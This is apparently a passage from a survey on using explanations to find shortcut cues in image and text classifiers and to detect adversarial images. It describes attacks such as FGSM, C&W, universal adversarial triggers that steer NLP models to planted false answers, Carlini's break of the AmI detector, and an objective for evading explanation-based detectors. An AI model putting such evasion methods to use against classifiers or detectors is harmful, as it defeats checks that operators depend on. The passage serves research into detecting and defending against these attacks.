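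Counterfactuals can reveal some cues that have no location. Before the repair, the counterfactuals for the Follicles model changed the size of the follicle; afterwards they changed the cells inside it, a difference a person can see at a glance. The result depends heavily on the image generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with an earlier one called ACE, CFKD left the score on Squares at 51.1% instead of raising it to 94.5%. One weakness they mention is that earlier generators tend to change features that cover few pixels, which is a serious drawback when the cue is the entire background.

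Another option is to explain the prediction in terms of patterns instead of pixels. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, start with a dictionary of small image patterns $d_1, \dots, d_K$, such as short strokes. Their method, DictXAI, approximates each image $x$ as a combination of a few of them by choosing the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

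$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

The first term keeps the combination close to the image, and the second sets most of the weights to zero. The method stores the difference between the image and the combination as a remainder, so the model still receives the exact original image. It then computes an attribution for each pattern. With leave-one-out, for example, the attribution of pattern $d_j$ is $f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$.

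Schnake and colleagues used DictXAI to clean training data. They added a watermark to every "6" in a collection of handwritten digits, trained a model, removed the patterns most closely associated with the watermark, and trained a new model on the result. They then tested the new model on images with the watermark spread evenly over all ten digits. At DictXAI's best setting, the new model matched one trained on clean data when the watermark was a dotted line whose position varied. It came within 0.7 percentage points for a fixed stripe and 0.2 for a small signature. Removing the pixels with the highest LRP scores was less successful and left grey patches with sharp edges in the images.

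The experiment used small images of digits, which are far simpler than tissue samples or photographs. Instead of relying on a human reviewer, the researchers gave every method a mask marking the watermark's location. The experiment tests how cleanly DictXAI can remove a known cue, but it does not show whether a person reading its explanations would have found the watermark unaided.

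## Finding wrong cues and weak points in text classifiers

An explanation of a text classifier's prediction is usually a short list of words, which a reader can judge in seconds. This is easier than working out what a cluster of image heatmaps has in common. An analyst can also add up a word's scores over a whole collection of texts.

Gradients are harder to interpret for text than for images. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a text changes by at least a character, so a gradient describes a change that no writer could make. Each word also enters the network as a vector of perhaps 300 numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each. The analyst must reduce these entries to one score per word, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector, or by multiplying it entry by entry with the word's own vector and adding up the results (gradient times input). Leave-one-out results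 are ambiguous because the output may change in response to the missing word or to the broken sentence it leaves behind. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the meaning, while deleting "film" leaves a fragment that few people would write.

### A classifier that relied on message headers

In "Why Should I Trust You?", Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of internet discussions. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

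To measure the effect of the misleading words, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was only 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the worse classifier. Most crowd workers picked the better one after comparing explanations of six posts, although they knew nothing about machine learning.

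Crowd workers could also improve the bad classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each new classifier to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers, each of which took about 11 minutes of human work. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that these pages existed. It rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. With SP-LIME, the workers removed about 200 words to produce each final classifier, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

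The task suited the method unusually well. The classifier used only the presence of single words, so deleting a word from its vocabulary removed the cue completely, and "Host" clearly has nothing to do with religion. Sundararajan and colleagues found an equally obvious fault in a model that predicts the type of answer a question needs. Integrated gradients showed that the model treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

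### Using ignored words to predict failures

A word with almost no attribution can be just as informative. If the word matters to the meaning, changing it should make the model fail. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested this on three question-answering models. They computed integrated gradients for the words of each question, with an empty question as the baseline.

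One model answered questions about images with 61.1% accuracy. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. But "symmetrical" had received little attribution, and the model still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were. They then replaced the subjects of many questions with unrelated nouns that consistently received low attribution. After this change, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

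The researchers also deleted every word except those that most often received the highest attribution. With "color" as the only word left, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. But it kept 44.3% even when the questions were completely empty, so most of the remaining accuracy came from guessing based on the image.

High attributions on unimportant words pointed to another weakness. Mudrakarta and colleagues put three empty phrases, built from generic words that the model relied on, in front of the questions. Accuracy fell to between 31.7% and 35.5%. With three similar phrases made of low-attribution words, it was between 49.8% and 55.7%. Any odd opening might confuse a model, so the evidence that the attributions were useful comes from this comparison, although three phrases of each kind is a small sample.

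The model that answered questions about tables was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. To find the nation with the most gold medals, it picked the first row, which worked only because the table was sorted by medals. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the test with rearranged tables.

For the third model, which answered questions about a paragraph, Mudrakarta and colleagues used misleading sentences that Jia and Liang had designed in 2017. Adding such a sentence to the paragraph should not change the answer, but it fooled the model in 508 of 1,000 cases. Attributions helped to predict which ones. The added sentence succeeded 60% of the time when it contained every high-attribution noun and adjective from the question, and 37% of the time when it lacked at least one. Attributions can therefore guide a search for failures, but they cannot reliably predict any single one.

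### Questions cut down to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important word from an input, recomputed the importance scores, and repeated this as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The remaining words were usually meaningless, although they ought to be the ones that matter. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

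The researchers found the same behaviour in three tasks: answering questions about paragraphs, answering questions about images, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The shortened inputs had between 1.5 and 2.3 words on average. People could not do what the models did, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76.1% with the full question to 40.6% with the shortened one. In most cases, they also had no clear preference between a shortened input and one with the same number of words removed at random.

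Some of these cases expose a fault in the model. In one, a paragraph described where two American football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the least important word by the gradient, so it was removed first, and the model still answered with the Broncos' training ground. The low score was accurate, since the model's answer didn't depend on the team's name.

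Other cases cast doubt on the explanations. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" ranked as the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only a low-scoring word had been removed in between. An analyst who looked at a single heatmap would not see this instability.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training had never given the models a reason to be unsure about fragments, so confidence was a poor guide to how much information a text contained. This matters for leave-one-out and LIME too, because both rely on the model's output for damaged text. As a remedy, the researchers continued training with the objective

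$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ runs over the shortened inputs and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average number of remaining words rose from 2.3 to 5.0 for questions about paragraphs, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for natural language inference, so the repair was partial.

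### Small rewordings and stray words

Attributions cover only the words in the input, so they cannot show that a model would fail on a different wording. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for such failures using only black-box access to the model. Their program paraphrased inputs by machine translation, kept the paraphrases that changed the model's answer, and generalised them into simple replacement rules. People then checked that the rules preserved the meaning.

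The rules revealed gaps in the training data that no heatmap would have shown. Changing "color" to "colour" in questions about images made 2.2% of a model's correct answers wrong, probably because Americans had written most of the questions. Changing "What" to "Which" made 3.9% wrong, because no question in the training data began with "Which". The automatic rules caused three to four times as many mistakes as rules written by machine learning experts. People still had to check the automatic rules, since on average the experts judged that only about 9 of the 20 proposed for image questions preserved the meaning.

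Retraining on reworded examples reduced errors caused by the accepted rules from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images, and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews. Accuracy on the original data did not change significantly. However, the tests used the same rules as the retraining, so the improvement may not extend to other rewordings.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that push a model towards a chosen answer regardless of the rest of the input. Unlike a backdoor trigger, these words exploit something the model learned in ordinary training. In natural language inference, adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model predict a contradiction for 99.4% of the pairs in which that sentence had followed from the first.

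The cause was a cue in the training data. The people who wrote the sentence pairs had often used negative words to create contradictions, and "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label of any word. In this case, a simple word count would have been enough to find the cue. When the researchers skipped the search and added "no", another word with a high association, the model's accuracy on the same kind of pair fell to about 2%.

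Word counts explained less about models that answer questions from paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its question word, such as "who" or "when", and added to each paragraph a fixed passage containing a false answer. One model then chose the false answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". It evidently selected text that fitted the type of question and made little use of what the question was about.

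### Tracing a prediction to training examples

When a classifier makes a mistake, influence functions can point to the training examples that contributed most to it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the technique from robust statistics to neural networks, and used it among other things to find errors in datasets. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied it to BERT, a language model that was then a common starting point for text classifiers. Their score for a training example $z_i$ is

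$$I(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L(x, \hat{y})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $x$ is the test input, $\hat{y}$ is the label that the model predicted for it, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Two gradients that point in similar directions give a high score: training on $z_i$ moved the parameters in a way that also favoured the prediction. A positive score means that the model would be less confident without that example. If the prediction was wrong, the analyst reads the examples with the highest scores and looks for wrong labels or for a feature that they share with the test input.

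The formula is exact only for models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining the model without the 10% of training examples that scored highest for a given test input. The model's confidence in its original prediction fell by an average of 6.0 percentage points for film reviews and 11.6 for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points for film reviews and raised it by 0.1 for natural language inference.

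One test case paired "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. None of the most influential training examples involved a switch between passive and active voice, but in all of them the two sentences shared many words. The model may therefore have relied on shared words instead of recognizing the change of voice. Highlighting words in the test pair would not have revealed this, because the cue would be the overlap between the sentences, not any particular word.

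Across many test cases, word highlights and influence scores agreed for film reviews and conflicted for natural language inference. Han and colleagues conclude that highlights suit tasks in which single words can determine the answer. They also warn that even if the influential training examples share a feature, the model may not have used it. Influence scores were also slow to compute, taking about ten minutes on a graphics processor to score 10,000 training examples for one test input.

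### How far methods disagree about a known cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in text classifiers to see which attribution methods would find them. They added artificial words to copies of some training examples and set the labels according to those words. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label, while in another, that word counted only if a second word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two words.

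To verify that a model had learned the cue, the researchers tested it on examples in which only the cue predicted the label. The models with planted cues scored almost 100%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers therefore knew that the planted words were the most important ones. They measured precision, the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue, using the top one word for a single-word cue and the top two for the others. The table shows the results on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word.

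| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
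| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The two gradient rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each vector to a number. For BERT, one reduction gives a nearly perfect detector and the other a poor one. Gradient times input had perfect precision on one-word cues in the LSTM, but only 0.29 in BERT. Even with the same LSTM architecture, its precision on a word in context fell to 0.35 when the reviews were about ten times longer. A score near 0.5 on a two-word cue often means that the method found only one of the words, so an analyst would learn only half of the rule.

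Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient vector to find simple word cues in BERT. Their results come from a single training run of each model and may not hold for other architectures. Their procedure is more widely useful than their ranking of methods, because an auditor who suspects a certain kind of cue can plant a similar one in a copy of the training data, train a second model and see which method finds it.

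### Repairing a classifier by switching off features

LIME's crowd workers removed words, which is only possible if the classifier treats each word separately. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people switch off a network's hidden features instead, meaning the numbers in its last layer before the output. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 features each. Using LRP, the researchers identified the phrases that activated each feature most strongly and displayed them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers said which class the cloud fitted, if any. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it by setting the matching column of a mask $Q$ to zero:

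$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ contains the features, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Finally, they retrained the last layer on the original data.

They tried this on the newsgroup problem and religion web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. The workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to people's names. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class that the classifier finds, fell slightly from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

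The results for gender bias were mixed. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies, the workers' votes reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 0.338 to 0.149, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.250 to 0.163. In a classifier for abusive language, the same procedure made the bias worse. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these because the abuse was relevant. Bias fell on most measures only when one annotator disabled every feature that involved gendered words (18 of 30 on average), but this also lowered accuracy.

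That failure shows one limit of the approach, since a feature that mixes good and bad evidence has no correct setting. Another limit is the amount of work, because thirty word clouds are manageable but the standard version of BERT has 768 features in its last layer. The researchers got less promising results even with LSTMs, whose features were harder to summarise.

### Shortcuts in newer language models

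The classifiers described so far are now mainly of historical interest, but larger models also use shortcuts. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that large language models still relied on word overlap, negation, position and style.

Newer research often tests for shortcuts without computing attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose cues, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. They kept the cues that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier used a cue, they had a language model remove it from the text while preserving the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's output. In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct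 label.

For natural language inference, this process selected ten cues, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. One cue combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This cue made the odds of a particular label ten times higher, but neither model relied on it. Counting words in the data would have been enough to find "nobody", but it would have wrongly flagged this cue as a weakness in the models.

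Ravuru and Srivastava also used the cues to repair a BERT classifier for toxic comments. They retrained its last layer with DFR, using the cues to form balanced groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. A simpler list of suspicious single words, filtered by the same statistical tests, gave 68.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the more elaborate cues.

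The same search found cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Length and formatting were associated with the labels in some parts of the collection, and in the safety part every response with an apologetic refusal had the same label. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues.

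In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the grammatical pattern of a sentence as a cue, which a list of highlighted words would be unlikely to reveal. They trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on facts from several subject areas, with a different sentence pattern for each area. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the subject, and 40% when the pattern came from another subject. With the matching pattern, it still gave the expected answer 93% of the time after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites.

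That experiment built the correlation into the training data, so it shows that language models can learn such a cue, but not how often they do. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models as their developers released them. When OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of short messages, switching to a pattern from another task reduced its accuracy from 85% to 48%, even though the meaning was the same. In the equivalent test on natural language inference, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers call their evidence on Llama 4 and GPT-4o speculative, partly because outsiders don't know exactly what data these models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

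## Detecting tampered images from their explanations

Attributions can also help find adversarial images among a classifier's inputs. An alteration too small to see can still change an image's attribution drastically, so an unusual attribution may be a sign that a normal-looking image has been tampered with.

Attacks and explanations often start from the same calculation. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the gradient that serves as an attribution also gives the direction in which a small change lowers the class score fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $J$:

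$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

If $J$ is $-\log f_c(x)$ for the true class $c$, its gradient is $-\nabla f_c(x)/f_c(x)$. The attack therefore darkens pixels with a positive attribution and brightens those with a negative one. These tiny changes add up, so if an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a gradient of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting them all by 0.01 in these directions lowers the class score by about 1.

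This explains why gradients are useful to attackers, but it doesn't imply that the altered image will have an unusual attribution, so researchers had to test that by experiment.

### Measuring the spread of the scores

Yang and colleagues compared leave-one-out maps before and after attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The scores of the altered images were more widely spread. To measure the spread, they used the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of all the scores in a map:

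$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi) = Q_{0.75}(\phi) - Q_{0.25}(\phi)$$

If a quarter of the pixels score below −0.01 and a quarter score above 0.02, the interquartile range is 0.03. A few extreme pixels hardly affect it. The standard deviation worked almost as well for detecting tampered images, and leave-one-out worked better than the other attribution methods tested, including integrated gradients. The researchers suspect that attacks tend to push images into unstable regions, where the classifier's output changes sharply.

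The simplest detector flags an image if its interquartile range exceeds a threshold, for example one that only 1% of clean images exceed. It works for attacks that stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, but it fails when the attacker aims for a confident wrong answer. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, lets the attacker choose the confidence. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

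$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 + a\,\max\Big\{F(x')_y - \max_{j \neq y} F(x')_j + c,\; 0\Big\}$$

where $F$ gives the logits, $y$ is the true class and $a$ balances the two terms. The second term disappears only once a wrong class leads the true one by at least $c$.

The softmax function helps explain why a large lead hides the attack. Suppose there are two classes, the wrong one leads by 1, and removing a certain pixel cuts the lead to 0.9. The probability of the wrong class then falls from 0.731 to 0.711. If the lead is 10 and removing the pixel still cuts it by 0.1, the probability falls by only about 0.000005. All the leave-one-out scores shrink in this way, and so does their spread.

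Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the middle layers. A high-confidence adversarial image starts out almost identical to the original and ends up firmly in another class, so its internal representation must drift away gradually from layer to layer. They expected neurons along the way to show signs of uncertainty that the output no longer shows. Applying leave-one-out to a neuron's activation $f_n$ instead of the output gives a map $\phi_{f_n}(x)$, so each neuron has its own interquartile range. Neurons work on different scales, so a common threshold would make little sense. Instead, a logistic regression combines the ranges into one probability that the image is altered:

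$$P(\text{altered}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - \sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(\phi_{f_n}(x))\big)}$$

This is the full ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out) method. Each run of the classifier produces the activations of every layer, so using more layers requires no extra runs. But even a 32 by 32 pixel image needs more than a thousand runs. The regression also needs examples of altered images to learn its weights, whereas the simple threshold needs only clean ones.

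### How well ML-LOO works

The tests used CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each attack, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 test images that the classifier had classified correctly. They trained the detectors on 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and tested them on the other 1,000 pairs.

Besides FGSM and C&W, the attacks included PGD, which takes many small gradient steps, and DeepFool, which looks for a minimal change by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. JSMA changes few pixels, and the Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions. The three rival detectors examine internal activations without computing attributions. KD+BU combines the density of similar activations with a measure of the model's uncertainty. LID estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy locally, and the Mahalanobis detector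 measures how far they lie from each class's typical activations.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier.

| Attack | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| C&W | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| JSMA | 0.614 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 |
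| Boundary | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| C&W, mixed confidence | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| PGD, mixed confidence | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.953 |

LID does almost as well as ML-LOO on several of the standard attacks. ML-LOO's advantage is clearest on images with mixed confidence, where all three other methods do much worse.

ML-LOO did less well at the low false alarm rates that a filter needs when tampering is rare. On CIFAR-100 with the DenseNet architecture, its AUROC against C&W was 0.958, but it caught only 7% of the altered images at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean ones. It caught 25% of mixed-confidence C&W images on CIFAR-10 at the same false alarm rate.

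The detector's performance also depended on which attacks were in its training data. When Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO only on C&W images, it scored 0.992 on DeepFool and 0.994 on Boundary, but 0.879 on PGD and 0.796 on FGSM. None of the attacks in these tests was designed to keep the attributions looking normal, so the results show how well ML-LOO catches attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

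### Other detectors based on explanations

Influence functions can flag adversarial images too, but most detectors of this kind use attributions. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a neural network to recognise altered images from SHAP values. They computed these values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which represent more abstract features, rather than for pixels. Each neuron had one value for every possible class, so with 64 neurons and ten classes, each CIFAR-10 image had a signature of 640 numbers.

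In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat, and the altered picture's signature contained parts of the patterns typical of both cars and cats. The detector's AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When the researchers left one attack at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it, the overall scores were 0.965 and 0.973. This is better evidence of generalisation than training on a single attack would give, although many of the attacks resemble one another. Training the CIFAR-10 detector required more than 10,000 altered images.

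A masking test requires no trained detector. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to the predicted class, blacked them out, and checked whether the label changed. They expected wrong predictions to depend on a small number of pixels and correct ones to depend on a broader set.

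On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label for 71% to 97% of the digitally altered images, depending on the attack. It changed the label for 98% to 99.7% of images with an adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like pattern that makes the classifier give a particular answer, such as "toaster". The evidence for that answer was concentrated in the patch, so masking a few of its pixels was usually enough to change the label. But the label also changed for 33% of clean images, which is far too many false alarms for a filter. Masking only 0.1% of pixels reduced this to 18%.

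Among digital attacks, detection rates were highest for C&W and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that fools the model. Their images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance might change the label. Masking the same number of random pixels would help show how much the attributions contribute to detection.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained their detector on clean images only. They computed gradient maps for the training images, sorted them by predicted class, and trained a small autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, so it does well on the kinds of input it has practised on. For a new image, the detector uses the autoencoder $g_c$ for the predicted class and raises an alarm if

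$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_c(\phi(x)),\, \phi(x)\big) > t_c$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error and $t_c$ is the threshold for that class. The average AUROC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range. Ko and Lim tested the detector only on MNIST, though. Handwritten digits on a plain background probably produce much more regular gradient maps than photographs do, and an autoencoder may find it harder to learn what is normal for a class as varied as "dog".

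### The dispute over Attacks Meet Interpretability

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI, a detector of adversarial images for face recognition models. They reasoned that a correct identification depends on features people can perceive, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial image works through neurons that don't correspond to such features.

AmI first finds the neurons that represent each feature. For the nose, it pastes other people's noses onto a face and records which neurons change by more than the median for their layer. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change by no more than the median. Tao and colleagues call the neurons that pass both tests witnesses. They repeated the procedure on ten images and took a majority vote.

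AmI then makes a modified copy of the network. The copy weakens strongly active neurons that are not witnesses and multiplies the activation $v$ of each witness by

$$1.15 + 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{v - \min}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the multiplier grows. Tao and colleagues reported using $\beta = 60$, chosen with the help of 100 clean images. AmI flags a picture if the original network and the copy identify different people.

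Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack against VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, with 100 altered images for each attack setting. AmI detected 94% of the altered images on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean images. Feature squeezing, an alternative method that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

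One of their tests casts some doubt on the explanation for this success. When they left out the witnesses for the nose, no detection rate fell by more than seven percentage points, but false alarms rose to 27.4%. The witnesses evidently helped keep the answers for clean images stable. Much of the detection may have come from just disturbing the network, since a disturbance easily changes a fragile wrong answer.

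*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini chose a wrong identity at random and, ignoring the defence, altered the picture until the original network identified it as that person with high confidence. He then checked whether the modified copy of the network agreed, and if it didn't, he tried another identity. He eventually succeeded with every picture, so the detection rate was 0%, below the false alarm rate. No pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit.

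The attack took a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 97% of them failed, so Carlini's result is compatible with a high detection rate for single images. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The attack was also untargeted (any wrong identity would do), so someone who wanted to pass as a particular person could not use random identities in this way. Carlini also criticised the 2018 paper for not stating a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how much of the image they may change.

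Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) re-examined both papers in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. Using the published code with the default $\beta = 60$, they got much lower detection rates than Tao and colleagues. They could match the original rates only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks. In the table, "first" and "next" are two ways of choosing the attacker's target identity, and BIM is a version of FGSM that takes several small steps.

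| Attack | Reported in 2018 | Repeated with $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, next | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that the original results came from tuning $\beta$. The match is limited evidence for this, because a search over $\beta$ could reproduce many different detection rates. They also found that the results varied with the operating system and the deep learning software, which might account for some of the gap. In any case, a defender cannot tune $\beta$ for each attack without knowing the attack in advance.

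They then tested Carlini's attack, using his code to generate new altered images because he had not released his own. With $\beta = 60$, AmI missed all four examples they show, as Carlini had found. With $\beta = 5$, it detected all four. They did not report how many clean images it flagged at that setting.

A lower $\beta$ makes false alarms more likely because it changes the copy of the network more. For a witness whose activation is ten standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is 1.30 with $\beta = 60$ and 2.01 with $\beta = 5$. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran AmI with $\beta = 5$ on 6,705 images produced by the C&W attack. It flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network still classified correctly. With $\beta = 60$, it flagged only 10 of 4,251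 correctly classified images.

The 92% was measured on failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so it is not exactly a false alarm rate for clean images. Still, a detector that flags 93% of its inputs is of little use. The two runs are also hard to compare. The run with $\beta = 60$ covered only 4,264 images, and only 13 of them had fooled the original network. Changing $\beta$ does not affect the original network, so either the missing images must have been very different from the rest or something else changed between the runs.

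Neither re-examination tested an attack designed for the new setting. The researchers took images that had got past AmI with $\beta = 60$ and retested them with a different $\beta$. Carlini's attacker would have looked for new images that got past the new setting. This might have taken many more attempts, since none of the 1,320 images that fooled the original network got past AmI with $\beta = 5$. But an attacker could target both networks at once, which Carlini expected to be much more efficient than random attempts. The retuned version therefore has not been shown to resist such an attacker, and its false alarms would probably rule it out anyway.

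### Manipulated and certified explanations

Attackers can manipulate explanations as well as predictions. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) cites a long line of research showing that an invisible change to an image can substantially alter its heatmap without changing the predicted class. An attacker could use such changes to make an adversarial image's heatmap look normal, or to make harmless images look suspicious until the operator stops trusting the alarms.

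To evade a detector, the attacker can add its anomaly score $D$ to the goal of the attack:

$$\min_{\delta}\; J(x + \delta, c') + \lambda\, D\big(\phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the wrong class $c'$ that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ is the weight on evading detection. Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker who must fool both the classifier and the attribution check has a harder task. That is plausible, but they tested only attacks designed to fool the classifier. Fidel and colleagues left attacks adapted to their detector to future work, noting that these would be difficult because the SHAP calculation is not directly differentiable. However, Carlini's attack on AmI did not use the detector's gradients.

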